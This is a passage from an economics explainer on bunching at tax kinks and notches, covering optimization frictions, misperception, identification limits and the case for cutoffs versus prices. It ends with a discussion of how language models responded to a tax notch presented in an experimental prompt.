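If she would give up 5 to avoid changing her hours, she moves down to the notch from 120 but not from 130. The share of people who don't respond should therefore grow with distance from the notch, so a share measured close to it is too low. For this reason, Kleven and Waseem treat the elasticities they get from the formula as lower bounds. To get an upper bound, they find the income at which the head count returns to normal and assume that everybody below it who stayed put did so because of frictions. This gives an upper bound because some of those people have low elasticities and were better off staying.

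After a correction for frictions, bunching among the self-employed is almost the same size at different notches. The correction also removes most of the difference in bunching between wage earners and the self-employed. The two groups seem to differ more in how easily they can respond to tax than in how much they care about it.

Most self-employed people just above the upper notches stay there even though they lose 2.5% of their gross income by doing so. Waseem concludes that, for most of them, the frictions of noticing the notch and adjusting to it must cost at least that much.

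### A small hassle can erase the pile at a kink

The losses at the kink in the table are only around 0.2% of take-home pay. Suppose each person finds the hassle of adjusting her income as bad as losing 1, or a little over 1% of her pay. Then nobody responds to the kink, and the pile of 34 people predicted by the theory disappears. The same hassle hardly affects the notch, which still draws people from incomes as high as 138, compared with 140 without the hassle.

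For a person who was already at her best income, a small error does little harm, because the change in effort nearly offsets the money she gains or loses. The loss from ignoring a kink therefore grows roughly with the square of the rise in the tax rate, while the loss from ignoring a notch grows in proportion to the rise. If the rate rose to 40% instead of 30%, the person at 110 would lose about four times as much by ignoring the kink and about twice as much by ignoring the notch.

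Chetty (2012), in *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions*, builds a general method on this idea. He measures frictions by how much loss people tolerate before they change their behaviour, and works out which elasticities are compatible with a given response. He finds that frictions weaken people's responses far more when they decide how much to earn than when they decide whether to work at all, presumably because more is at stake in deciding whether to work.

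A steep enough kink is harder to ignore. Under the 79% rate that holds the same people as the 30% notch, the person at 110 would lose 4.6 by ignoring the cutoff. If adjusting is a hassle as bad as losing 1, only people who would have gone over by less than about 2 stay above the line. The same hassle wouldn't keep anyone slightly above the line at the 30% notch. So even if a steep kink and a notch would hold the same people under perfect optimization, modest frictions produce some small breaches at the kink.

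### Who ends up in a dominated region?

Taxpayers in Pakistan calculate their own tax, so researchers can look for returns where the tax doesn't match the income. The people who filed those returns probably misread the rates or the form. Waseem found such mismatches on about 15–30% of self-employed returns in dominated regions, compared with 5–10% of those just below the notches.

Misreading the schedule is therefore part of the explanation, but most people in dominated regions calculated their tax correctly. Some may have learned about the notch only when they filled in the return, after the year's work was done. Wage earners often have fixed hours and pay, so knowing about a notch may not help them much.

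Kleven and Waseem also found that people in the first 500 rupees above a notch were disproportionately those who hadn't filed a return in earlier years or who had been just above a notch before. Rigid jobs can't easily explain the repetition, because with inflation at 10–20% a year, someone whose pay kept up with prices would soon have left such a narrow band. Some people apparently kept making the same mistake. Firms and people with high incomes were less likely to be in this range.

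The mistakes became less common over time. Between 2006 and 2009, the share of self-employed filers in dominated regions fell, especially among those who filed every year, and the share in the bunching range rose. Almost nobody stayed in a dominated region for more than three years, though new people kept entering. Four years of data can't show whether frictions would eventually have disappeared.

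### Learning where the kink is

Better evidence that knowledge matters comes from the first kink of the US Earned Income Tax Credit, the income at which the refund reaches its maximum. Chetty and colleagues found that in 2008, self-employed people who reported exactly that income made up 6.5% of all claimants in Chicago but only 0.6% in Rapid City, South Dakota. Across the country, this sharp bunching nearly tripled between 1996 and 2009.

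Many things differ between Chicago and Rapid City, so the researchers followed people who moved. Those who went to an area with more bunching started reporting incomes that earned them larger refunds, while those who went to an area with less bunching kept their larger refunds. If local job markets or tax enforcement explained the difference, people should have adjusted in both directions. Knowledge would explain why they didn't, because people who have learned where the kink is don't forget it when they move.

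Sharp bunching was also more common where there were many other claimants, more professional tax preparers and more Google searches about tax. Differences in how honestly people filed explained little of the variation. In areas with little bunching, self-employed people's reported incomes hardly changed after they had a first child, even though this made them eligible for a much larger credit.

Tax audits show that most of the sharp bunching was false reporting, so neighbours were largely learning from each other which income to report. But wage earners, whose employers report their pay separately, also responded more to the credit in these areas. Where knowledge was greatest, their earnings responded to the rising part of the credit nearly three times as strongly as the national average. Few employees can control their annual pay precisely, so this response didn't produce a visible spike,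 and Chetty and colleagues could detect it only by comparing areas.

In Norway, a change to disability benefits came close to a direct experiment. Recipients can work part-time, and in 2015 the government introduced a new kink, an earnings level above which they lost part of their benefit. That June, officials sent letters explaining where the kink was and how steeply benefits fell above it, but only to people they forecast would exceed it based on their pay from January to May. The forecasts were often wrong because monthly pay fluctuates, so some people got a letter while similar people did not.

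In *Labor Supply Responses to Learning the Tax and Benefit Schedule*, Kostøl and Myhre (2021) estimate an elasticity of 0.06 for people who didn't get a letter and 0.15 for those who did. They use notches in the same benefit system to estimate that the elasticity would be 0.3 without frictions. The letter therefore closed a bit more than a third of the gap between 0.06 and 0.3, and they conclude that poor information explains at least 30% of that gap.

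That share is uncertain. An earlier draft with the same title, Kostøl and Myhre (2020), attributed two-thirds of the increase in frictions after the reform to misperception. In that draft, employment among people who received a letter fell by 17% in the second half of the year relative to those who didn't, so they were not just reporting their income differently. The effect on earnings lasted into 2016. Among people who didn't get a letter, the elasticity fell from 0.2 before the reform to 0.06 after it. A new cutoff can look harmless at first because people haven't learned about it yet.

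The letter also pointed people to a website where they could calculate their disposable income at different earnings levels, so some of its effect may have come from help with the arithmetic. Even with the letter, the response was only half of what Kostøl and Myhre expect without frictions, which leaves a large gap to be explained by rigid jobs and other obstacles.

### Paid advisers and AI advisers

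If people fail to bunch because they lack information or struggle with the arithmetic, a professional should help. Anagol and colleagues found that South African small businesses with a paid tax practitioner landed closer to the kinks in the tax schedule than those without one.

One model for measuring precision assumes that people can't choose just any income. An employee may be able to take one extra shift or two, and a business owner may have to put a large payment in this tax year or the next. In the model, each taxpayer draws a random set of possible incomes and picks the best. The average distance between neighbouring options is the "lumpiness" of her choices. At a kink, lumpiness spreads the spike of taxpayers into a tent shape that peaks at the cutoff and has tails on both sides.

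Having only a few earnings levels to choose from puts some people in the dominated region above a notch even when they understand the rules. If the notch is at 100, someone who can earn only 70 or 103 may well choose 103, even though she would rather earn 100. Some of the people Kleven and Waseem count as unresponsive could be like her.

The businesses with a practitioner had a narrower tent, but the standard method gave statistically indistinguishable elasticities for the two groups. That method adds up the excess mass near the kink and ignores its shape, so it can miss a difference in precision. It also tends to underestimate elasticities when choices are lumpy, because some of the pile falls outside the range the researcher sets aside for it. This raises the estimated counterfactual and makes the pile look smaller. In Anagol and colleagues' simulations, the standard estimate was up to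 50% too low. In the South African data, it was about half of their own estimates, which range from 0.2 to 0.5 at the middle and upper kinks.

The comparison doesn't show that the practitioners caused the precision, because businesses choose whether to hire one, and those that do may keep better books anyway. There is also evidence against a large effect of advice. Kostøl and Myhre's draft cites a study by Chetty and Saez (2013), which found that information from tax preparers had no effect, on average, on how much recipients of the US credit earned.

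AI systems can now give tax advice too. *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 645 households in Dallas County, Texas. All of them got access to a website with personalised information on how to appeal against their property tax. A random half also got an AI chatbot that could answer questions about their case, and 78% of those households used it. The chatbot raised the share of households that filed an appeal without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%, with a smaller increase among less-advantaged households. The experiment didn't test whether people aimed for a cutoff, so it isn't evidence about bunching.

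### Kinks that people mistake for notches

Some people bunch without understanding the rules. One example is the US Social Security earnings test, which applies to people who claim their pension early and keep working. In 2019, claimants under 66 lost one dollar of benefits for every two dollars they earned above $17,640.

Most of that money comes back later. *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets* (Gelber, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 63-year-old with a monthly benefit of $1,000 who earns $23,640. She is $6,000 over the limit, so she loses $3,000, or three months of benefits. Her monthly benefit then rises by about $16.50 once she reaches the normal retirement age. On average, the higher payments roughly make up for the lost benefits.

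Just above the limit, the exchange is much better than fair. Going even slightly over counts as a month of lost benefits, which raises the later pension by five-ninths of 1%. For this woman, that is about $5.56 a month in return for losing a few cents or dollars now. People near the limit who understood the rule should therefore aim to earn slightly more than $17,640.

Gelber and colleagues checked the tax records of all US residents with a Social Security number who were born between 1939 and 1954. People bunched at the limit, nearly all of them just below it.

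A pile around an earnings limit can sit mostly below it simply because higher incomes are rarer than lower ones. But Gelber and colleagues found the same lopsided pile at ages when incomes were spread almost evenly around the limit. They also looked at people who had earned much more than the limit just before the test applied to them. Under the standard model, these people should have tended to stop above the limit as they reduced their earnings, but they overwhelmingly went below it too.

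Gelber and colleagues' favoured explanation is "spotlighting", which means mistaking the rate on the next dollar for the rate on every dollar. Someone who does this would see the kink as a huge notch. She would think that earning $17,641 cuts her benefits by half of all her earnings, or about $8,820, when it actually cuts them by 50 cents.

A notch can also make people stop working entirely, which a kink shouldn't do at the cutoff. Gelber and colleagues found a small drop in employment among people who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the limit. They infer from its small size that few people both make the mistake and are unable to adjust their hours, since those are the people who would have to quit.

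Similar confusion may occur elsewhere. After Pakistan's 2008 reform, the limited bunching at the new kinks was on the lower side. In South Africa, businesses and individuals bunch below the income where tax begins, as if it were a notch. Anagol and colleagues suggest that taxpayers there either misunderstand the rate or want to avoid the nuisance of making a payment, which would be a real notch. Businesses with a paid practitioner showed less of this pattern.

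Suppose everyone in the earlier example mistook the 30% kink for a 30% notch. People who would have earned up to 140 under the flat tax would then stop at 100. An economist who knew they had come down from as high as 140 and applied Saez's kink formula would calculate an elasticity of about 2.5, ten times the true value. If people later learned that it was a kink, only those who would have earned up to 103.4 would stay, and the number of people at 100 would fall by more than 90%. Someone who would have earned 130, for example, would go back up to 125.7.

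The opposite mistake, called ironing, is to respond to the average tax rate rather than the rate on the next unit. Under the kinked tax, the average rate at an income of 110 is still only 20.9%, so someone who irons barely notices the change. Because the average rate doesn't jump at a kink, these people don't bunch there, but they would if they understood the schedule. So correcting mistakes can increase or reduce bunching at a kink, depending on which mistake is more common there.

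### One spike, several explanations

Even if everyone optimized perfectly, with no frictions or misperceptions, a pile at a kink would be hard to interpret. Its size depends on both the elasticity and the number of people who would have been just above the kink if it weren't there, and nobody can observe that number.

The two invented populations below both face a tax rate that rises from 20% to 30% at 100.

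| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| People per unit of income below 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Who stops at 100 | Those who would have earned 100 to 103.4 | Those who would have earned 100 to 106.9 |
| People per unit in that stretch, without the kink | 10 | 4.9 |
| People per unit above that stretch, without the kink | 10 | 9.7 |
| People at exactly 100, with the kink | 34 | 34 |
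| People per unit above 100, with the kink | 10.3 | 10.3 |

The tax returns from A and B look identical at every income. People in B are twice as responsive as people in A, but without the kink, B would have had half as many people as A at each income just above 100. The kink moves everyone in that range to 100, so the returns don't show the difference.

The example generalizes. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) prove in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that for almost any income distribution with a pile at a kink, and for any positive elasticity, some distribution of abilities fits the data exactly. In their illustration, elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 explain an income distribution modelled on US tax data equally well. A smaller kink or a larger sample doesn't help, because there is still one equation with two unknowns.

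Researchers get an answer by assuming something about the hidden stretch, usually that it continues the pattern on either side. That is often reasonable, because a dip as deep as the one in population B would need an explanation, especially if it started exactly where the tax rate changes. But the assumption can affect the result a lot.

Bertanha and colleagues tested this on self-employed married people at the US credit's kink. The traditional method gives an elasticity of 0.77. If they assume only that the ability distribution isn't too steep, they can conclude only that the elasticity is at least 0.48. When they use other information about the taxpayers to predict the hidden stretch, they get 0.55. An economist choosing the top tax rate would set it at 48% if the elasticity were 0.48, but at 37% if it were 0.77. Among unmarried self-employed people, the estimates depended much less on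 the method.

Goff's *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* also gives a range instead of a single number. He assumes a limit on how quickly the head count can rise or fall within the hidden stretch. To check this, he collected graphs from 27 published bunching papers, two-thirds of which included a comparison distribution, such as incomes before the cutoff existed. The assumption usually held, and where it failed, the violations were often small and mainly involved things other than money. His ranges widen when he allows for people who miss the cutoff they aim for.

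### What a notch adds

A notch is most useful for separating weak preferences from strong frictions. Suppose 34 people bunch at the kink in the example. The population could have an elasticity of 0.25 and no frictions, or an elasticity of 0.5 with half the people unresponsive, which also gives about 34. At the 30% notch, the dominated region between 100 and 114 would be empty in the first population and half full in the second.

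In theory, a notch also solves the problem of the hidden stretch. The gap above it ends at 135.4 if everyone has an elasticity of 0.25 and at 148.9 if everyone has an elasticity of 0.5, however many people there are at each income. Bertanha and colleagues prove that this empty interval is enough to determine the elasticity. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that in real data the interval is never empty. The size of the pile at a notch, as at a kink, depends on how many people would otherwise have been in the stretch above, so Kleven and Waseem's estimates still have to assume a smooth counterfactual distribution.

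Blomquist and colleagues show that the elasticity can be found if the same population faces two different schedules, as long as some people choose incomes taxed at different rates under the two. More data from a single schedule wouldn't be enough. To compare two schedules for taxpayers, researchers have to wait for a reform and hope that nothing else changes. The comparison should be much easier with AI agents, because an experimenter can run the same agent on the same task with and without the cutoff.

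### What would change for a better optimizer?

Fewer frictions should make people respond more sharply at both kinks and notches. Whether the gap between the two responses also narrows depends on what kind of frictions people face.

If everyone faces a modest hassle, removing it would increase bunching much more at kinks than at notches. In the example with a hassle cost of 1, the number of people bunching would rise from 0 to 34 at the kink, but only from about 380 to 400 at the notch. If instead 90% of people can't respond at all and the rest respond freely, removing the frictions would multiply bunching by ten at both, and the notch would still have about twelve times as many people as the kink.

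The evidence is mixed on whether people respond more when the stakes are higher. In Norway, about the same share of people failed to respond to large notches as to small ones, which suggests that frictions are all or nothing. But Kostøl and Myhre's draft cites an experiment by Morrison and Taubinsky (2019) in which people judged incentives more accurately when more money was at stake. That fits the idea that attention takes modest effort, which people make only when it is worth it.

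These studies are all about people, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. An agent that reads the whole rule and calculates the penalty correctly wouldn't mistake a kink for a notch or ignore a 0.2% loss because the arithmetic was tedious. It might still face lumpy choices, for example if it can only rent computers in blocks of eight. If such an agent weighs penalties as the standard model assumes and can control the measured quantity closely, it should stop exactly at kinks that most wage earners ignore. Bunching at kinks and notches would then differ less than in the data on wage earners, but notches would still cause more of it, because a notch with the same rates draws agents from much further away even when nobody makes mistakes.

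## Why do lawmakers use cutoffs, and when are they the better design?

Economists generally dislike notches, and in theory a government that could choose any tax schedule would never use one. But in practice rules cost money to administer, and officials often know what behaviour they want better than they know how much harm each breach does. A cutoff can then be the better choice, especially if the harm rises steeply around a known danger point.

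### The case against notches

Under the US Gas Guzzler Tax, getting past a step saves a carmaker about $800 per car on average, and an extra tenth of a mile per gallon can be enough. Sallee and Slemrod put the social benefit of better fuel economy at $800 for each additional mile per gallon, which makes a tenth worth about $80. A carmaker just short of a step may therefore spend up to ten times what the improvement is worth to society.

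The notches they studied rewarded carmakers at an average rate of $4,720 per mile per gallon. Slemrod reports that the resulting changes to cars cost more than they were worth, and that the net loss was five times the net gain that a smooth incentive would have produced.

Notches also treat nearly identical cases very differently, and people spend money to get on the better side. Slemrod has heard that some buyers in Jerusalem avoid the higher property tax on apartments over 120 square metres by buying two smaller adjacent ones and knocking down the wall between them. In Indonesia, which taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, manufacturers developed a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, dealers soon sold panel trucks with windows and upholstered back seats. Buyers would probably have preferred ordinary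 cars if the tax had been the same.

The theoretical objection to notches goes back to the economist James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that the best possible income tax never takes more than 100% of the next unit of income. A notch takes more than 100% at the cutoff, which is pointless. In the earlier example, the tax rate on all income rises from 20% to 30% at 100, and the dominated region ends at 114.3. If the government instead taxed income between 100 and 114.3 at 100%, and left the tax on higher incomes unchanged, people who optimise would make the same choices as before, because none of them would choose an income in that range under either schedule.

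The two schedules do differ for people who can't adjust their income. Someone stuck at 105 takes home 73.5 under the notch and 80 under the alternative. In Pakistan, most people in the dominated regions stayed there, so a notch mainly hurt those who hadn't noticed it or couldn't adjust.

This argument assumes that the government can give the schedule any shape at no cost. If it can't, a notch may be its best option.

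### Why cutoffs survive

Kleven and Slemrod both ask why notches are nevertheless so common. One reason is that some duties are all-or-nothing. A French firm either has a works council or doesn't, and it is hard to imagine a gradual transition from simplified value-added tax accounts to full ones.

Exempting small firms can also save money. Suppose it costs a tax office 500 a year to deal with a firm of any size. If it collects 300 from a small shop, it loses 200, before counting the shop's own paperwork. Slemrod cites work showing that such fixed costs can justify treating firms differently by size, even though this distorts how large they become. Software that cut the cost from 500 to 50 would remove most of the reason for the exemption.

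In theory, each good should have its own tax rate, but that would be impractical to administer because there are too many goods and new ones appear all the time. Governments instead sort goods into a few classes by their characteristics, and every boundary between classes is a notch. Kleven and Slemrod recommend drawing the boundary close enough to the lightly taxed product that nobody gains by inventing something in between, such as the eight-seat motorcycle.

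Administrative cost is a weaker argument for cutoffs where the measured quantity is already a number. Since 2004, German income tax rates have risen continuously over part of the scale. In 2010, the rate on the next euro rose in a straight line from 14% at an income of about €8,000 to 24% at about €13,500. Some observers think free government filing software makes this manageable. US lawmakers have also smoothed out a notch. In 2009, a planned $8,000 tax credit for first-time home buyers would have ended abruptly at an income of $75,000 for single people, but a later version phased it out.

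Another argument for cutoffs is that they limit disputes. In Slemrod's example, every student graded from 0 to 100 has a reason to argue for one more point. With letter grades, only students near a boundary do, but they argue harder. Which system causes less trouble depends on how many people are near a boundary, and a notch tends to increase that number because people move toward it.

Notches may also get people's attention better than gradual changes. Slemrod called this speculation in 2013, and the evidence since is mixed. Dutch benefit recipients didn't bunch even at notches, while American pensioners treated a kink as if it were a notch. Slemrod estimated that at least half of undergraduates starting a public finance course think the kinks in the US income tax are notches, and that about a quarter still think so at the end. If people see notches where there are none, a government might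 get much of the attention without imposing a real notch, but only while people stay confused.

### When a notched subsidy is cheaper

*Notches* (Blinder and Rosen, 1984) argues that a notch can cost less than a smooth incentive that achieves the same thing. Its main example is a government that wants people to give more to charity.

A smooth subsidy pays a share of every donation, including donations people would have made anyway. With a notch, the government pays a fixed grant to anyone who gives at least a minimum amount. If the minimum is higher than most people would give without the grant, nearly all the money goes to people who have increased their giving.

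Blinder and Rosen simulated this with 499 people who had equal incomes but differed in how much they liked giving. Without a subsidy, these people gave 24.3 units in total, where one unit is one person's income. A 20% subsidy raised the total to 30.5. Blinder and Rosen then looked for grants that would produce the same total.

| | 20% subsidy | Grant of 1.5% of income for giving at least 11.6% | Grant of 16.4% of income for giving at least 3% |
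|---|---|---|---|
| Total giving | 30.5 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| Cost to the government | 6.1 | 2.6 | 81.9 |
| Loss from distorted choices | 0.62 | 1.19 | 1.04 |
| Total loss if raising 1 in tax does 0.2 of damage | 1.8 | 1.7 | 17.4 |
| Total loss if raising 1 in tax does 0.4 of damage | 3.1 | 2.2 | 33.8 |

The "loss from distorted choices" is the subsidy's cost minus its value to the people who get it, who would have preferred the money without conditions. This loss is larger under the notches because a few people change their behaviour a lot, whereas the smooth subsidy changes everyone's a little. But the government also has to raise the money through taxes, which do economic damage too.

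The grant with the 11.6% minimum does well because even the most generous donors in the simulation would give only about 10% of their income without the grant, so everyone who receives it has raised their giving to qualify. By contrast, about 80% of the money spent on the smooth subsidy goes to donations that people would have made anyway.

The result depends on the donors and the tax system. From the figures in the table, the smooth subsidy would beat this grant if raising 1 in tax did less than about 0.16 of damage. The smooth subsidy was also very slightly better when donors were more sensitive to the price of giving and the damage was 0.2. Most importantly, the government has to know roughly how much people would give without the grant. If it sets the minimum too low, as in the last column, it pays almost everybody, at thirteen times the cost of the smooth subsidy.

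Blinder and Rosen also acknowledged that donors could game the grant. If it required a donation of $1,000, someone who normally gave $500 a year could give $1,000 every other year, and two such people could pool their receipts. They thought a notch would work better for home ownership than for saving, because the government could subsidise one house per family, whereas people could easily move money in and out of an account to appear to have saved a lot in one year.

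### Prices and sanctions

Whether to use a cutoff also depends on what officials know. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which people pay for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing something forbidden. Lawmakers can apply either to the same behaviour.

Suppose a factory would discharge 100 tonnes of waste a year into a river if nobody intervened. Cutting the first tonne costs the factory about 1, the second about 2, and so on, so cutting x tonnes costs roughly x²/2.

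The factory complies with a limit of 60 tonnes backed by a fine of 2,000, because cutting 40 tonnes costs only 800. It would do the same if the fine were 1,000 or 4,000. But if officials move the limit to 50 tonnes, the factory cuts to 50, which costs 1,250 and is still cheaper than the 2,000 fine.

Now suppose officials drop the limit and charge 40 for every tonne. The factory again discharges 60 tonnes, since cutting another tonne would cost it more than 40. If the charge rises to 50, the factory cuts its discharge to 50 tonnes. The amount it discharges under a price depends on the size of the payment, whereas under a sanction it depends on where officials set the limit.

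A typical sanction is more than large enough to deter most people, according to a summary of Cooter's article in *Regulation* magazine (1985). Few people are close to indifferent between obeying and breaking the rule, so a moderate change in the sanction, or in how often officials impose it, changes few decisions.

This fails if the penalty is too small. With a fine of 700, the factory would pay it and discharge the full 100 tonnes, because complying would cost more. Pakistan's tax notches were small enough for their size to matter, since more people bunched at the larger ones. The US limits on chip exports to China fit Cooter's account of sanctions better, because Nvidia redesigned its products whenever officials moved the line.

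Cooter therefore advises officials to use a sanction if they know how much of an activity is right but can't measure the harm in each case, and a price if they can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is right. A town may have a good idea of what speed is safe outside a school, but not of how much harm each extra kilometre per hour does. It may know what it costs to bury a tonne of rubbish, but not how much rubbish each restaurant should produce. The choice could reverse in either case if the town learned what it was missing.

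Cooter also thought that some wrongs shouldn't be allowed at any price. Even if lawmakers could measure the harm from those wrongs precisely, that would be no reason to switch to a price.

### When harm rises steeply

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman asked what officials should do if they don't know exactly what compliance will cost. If they did know, a price and a limit could achieve the same result, as in the factory example.

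Suppose instead that each tonne the factory cuts turns out to cost either 10 more or 10 less than officials expect, with equal probability. The factory still discharges 60 tonnes under the limit. Under the charge of 40, it discharges 70 tonnes if cutting costs more than expected and 50 if it costs less.

Whether this variation is good or bad depends on the river. In a large river, every tonne might do 40 of harm, however many came before it. In a small one, an extra tonne might do no harm when the yearly total is around 50 tonnes, but the harm from each extra tonne might then rise steadily as the fish start to die, reaching 40 at 60 tonnes and 80 at 70.

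The table shows the average loss compared with what officials could achieve if they knew the factory's costs.

| | Large river, constant harm | Small river, steeply rising harm |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 60 tonnes | 50 | 10 |
| Charge of 40 per tonne | 0 | 160 |

The charge works perfectly for the large river because the factory cuts less when cutting is expensive, as officials would want. For the small river, the right amount is between 58 and 62 tonnes whatever the costs turn out to be, so the limit is nearly right and the charge is badly wrong.

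In Weitzman's model, the limit is better if the harm from the next tonne rises faster than the cost of cutting another tonne, and the charge is better if it rises more slowly. In the small river, the harm from the next tonne rises by 4 with each tonne and the cost of cutting another rises by 1, so the limit is better. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect the comparison unless it is linked to the costs, because the factory doesn't respond to the harm under either rule.

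Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to provide them would be inefficient, because some could provide them more cheaply than others. But offering a price for each flight would leave the number of flights uncertain, and too few could be disastrous.

The number of polluters can reverse the result. Suppose ten small factories replace the large one, each a tenth of its size, and their costs vary independently. Under a charge, those with high costs discharge more and those with low costs discharge less, so the total stays much closer to 60 tonnes. By Weitzman's formula, the charge beats individual limits by 30, even on the small river. With four factories, the two rules tie. Having more factories doesn't help if they all use the same technology and their costs rise together.

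Weitzman compared only a single price with a single quantity, because he wanted messages simple enough for officials to use. In this example, a rising charge would work better than either. If officials charged the factory for each tonne according to the harm it did, starting near zero at 50 tonnes and reaching 80 at 70 tonnes, the factory would choose 58 or 62 tonnes on its own, and the loss would be zero. This charge is a graded penalty, because it rises without a jump, and it works better here than a hard limit even near a danger point.

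But to set it, officials need to know how the harm rises and measure every tonne. Weitzman notes that measurement may be impossible for an open-pit mine whose pollution seeps into the ground, but that it is easy to check whether the mine has installed the right equipment. Officials have to use a cutoff when they can see only whether someone has passed or failed.

### When nobody knows where the line is

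In the example so far, the factory knows exactly where the limit is. Many legal limits, such as a duty to take "reasonable" care, are vaguer, and people find out what they mean only when a court decides.

Suppose the fine is still 2,000, but a court is equally likely to set the limit anywhere between 50 and 70 tonnes. The factory now cuts its waste to 50 tonnes. Going up to 55 would save it about 240 but carry a one-in-four chance of the fine, an expected cost of 500.

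Another factory nearby would pay twice as much to cut its discharge. It would comply with a clear limit of 60 tonnes, spending 1,600. Under the vague limit, it would have to spend 2,500 to be safe, while cutting to 60 tonnes would cost 1,600 and still leave a 50% chance of the fine. Its cheapest option is to discharge the full 100 tonnes and pay 2,000. The vague limit therefore leads the first factory to keep a safety margin and the second to ignore the rule.

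*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) analyses this problem in general and identifies two opposing effects. An offender might escape punishment, which weakens the incentive to comply, but each further step towards compliance also reduces the chance of punishment, which strengthens that incentive. If the penalty jumps at the line, either effect can be larger, even when courts are equally likely to be too strict or too lenient, so their errors don't necessarily cancel out. People who dislike risk lean further towards caution.

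Calfee and Craswell found that if the penalty instead starts from zero at the line and rises with the harm, uncertainty only ever leads to too little compliance. A slight breach brings almost no penalty, so a safety margin has little benefit. Suppose the first factory pays 40 for each tonne above the limit, which is just enough to hold it at a clear limit of 60. When the limit could be anywhere from 50 to 70, the factory goes up to about 67.

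Officials could correct this by raising the charge. At 60 tonnes the factory has a 50% chance of being over the line, so doubling the charge to 80 brings the factory back to 60 tonnes. This follows the traditional advice to divide a penalty by the probability of punishment. With a charge of 160, the factory would drop to about 56 tonnes, so a steep enough kink can also produce a margin below the line. For a penalty that jumps, Calfee and Craswell showed that the traditional advice sets the penalty too high. If people are already too cautious, officials should lower it.

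Uncertainty can be expensive even for someone who never pays a fine. The vague limit raises the first factory's costs from 800 to 1,250, so the factory would be better off with a clear limit of 51 tonnes, even though that is stricter than the average limit a court would set. Baker and Raskolnikov use similar reasoning in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* to explain why large companies sometimes accept less favourable rules if they are clear.

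A clear line is also easier to aim for. In the United States, a worker's tax status as an employee or independent contractor depends on a test with twenty factors, many of them hard to measure. Rulings gradually reveal which combinations of factors make a worker an employee, and Slemrod expects people to start bunching once the line becomes clear.

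## How have AI systems behaved at cutoffs?

In a 2026 experiment, language models avoided the dominated region above a tax notch more reliably than people did. Simulated taxpayers that learn by trial and error have reduced their tax by shifting income between years. When developers cap the length of a model's answers during training, the answers may end up near the cap or only half that long, depending on the training method.

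The AI systems in this research chose working hours, earned coins in a simulated economy or wrote answers of different lengths, and none of the studies measured power. Answer length is probably the closest of these to something a developer would want to limit, because longer answers use more computing.

The results also cover three different things: the optimal choice under a rule, the behavior of a system trained under the rule, and the response of a finished model that only reads about the rule in a prompt. The theory predicts the optimum, which is the choice that scores highest. A system trained under the rule may settle on a different choice, because training is an imperfect search. A finished model may never have encountered anything like the rule in training, so its response could come from habits it learned on other tasks.

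### A tax notch in a prompt

In *What can LLMs tell us about the ETI?* (ETI is the elasticity of taxable income), DeBacker and Ghenis (2026) gave OpenAI models a task that economists had designed for people. In each of 16 rounds, the model had between 14 and 30 hours available and had to say how many it would work at $20 an hour.

Some rounds had a flat tax of 25% or 50%. Others had a notch, with all earnings taxed at 25% for anyone who worked up to 20 hours and at 50% for anyone who worked longer. A change after the eighth round either added or removed the notch.

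The table shows how often people and models stayed on the low side of 20 hours.

| Subjects | With the notch | With either flat tax |
|---|---|---|
| People | 78–88% | 46–54% |
| Language models | 89–97% | 45–52% |

(DeBacker and Ghenis label these shares as less than 20 hours. They presumably include exactly 20, which is the best choice under the notch for anyone who has that many hours.)

About half the choices were on the low side even under a flat tax, because many rounds didn't offer much more than 20 hours. If every number of hours from 14 to 30 was equally likely, subjects could cross the notch in only 10 rounds out of 17. In those rounds, people would have crossed it about 20–37% of the time and the models about 5–19%.

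The models were also more consistent than people. Their hours changed sharply when the tax changed, whereas people's choices were noisy and showed some learning. When a flat tax replaced the notch, people worked 8.3% more and the models 9.5% more, a difference that could easily be chance. But the same regression explained 81% of the variation in the models' hours and only 25% in people's.

### Every choice above 20 hours is a mistake

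Someone who works 20 hours in this task earns $400 and keeps $300. If she works 21 hours, she earns $420 and keeps $210. Each further hour adds $10 to her take-home pay, so she gets back to $300 only at 30 hours, the most anyone could work.

Working between 20 and 30 hours therefore earns less than stopping at 20, and working 30 hours earns the same. Because working past 20 hours never earns more, the task tests whether a subject avoids an obvious error. It doesn't reveal how the subject weighs money against effort.

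DeBacker and Ghenis nevertheless use the bunching to estimate an elasticity of at least 0.53. Kleven and Waseem's notch formula doesn't support that figure. The dominated region ends at exactly 30 hours, and the marginal buncher can't come from above that point. Even people with zero elasticity leave a dominated region, so the data are compatible with any elasticity from zero upwards.

The models' elasticity seems to have been close to zero, because they used nearly all their hours under both the 25% and 50% flat taxes, even though the higher rate cuts the reward for an hour's work by a third. This fits the prompt, which didn't mention tiredness, free time or any other downside of working. A model that just calculates take-home pay would work every available hour under a flat tax and stop at 20 hours under the notch.

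The participants in the human experiment had a reason to work less. The draft by DeBacker and Ghenis omits the full reference for that experiment but gives the initials PKNF and the year 2024, which match *Tax System Design, Tax Reform, and Labor Supply* by Pfeil, Kasper and colleagues (2024). That paper reports an online experiment on adding and removing a notch, with 522 participants. *The Effect of Notches on Labor Supply* (Feld, Necker and Pfeil, 2022) is a registered plan that appears to be for the same experiment. Under the plan, participants chose an income in each round, and the software then picked one round at random and made them transcribe enough text to earn that income.

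A longer working day could therefore mean more typing for people, while a language model only had to name a number. The extra typing may be why people used only 85–93% of their hours under flat taxes.

People also responded differently depending on which tax came first. *Asymmetric labor supply responses to tax rate reform* (Pfeil, Kasper and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, reports that they worked more when a flat tax replaced the notched one but didn't work less when the notch was introduced. DeBacker and Ghenis estimate an effect only for removing the notch, so it isn't clear whether the models' responses also depended on the order.

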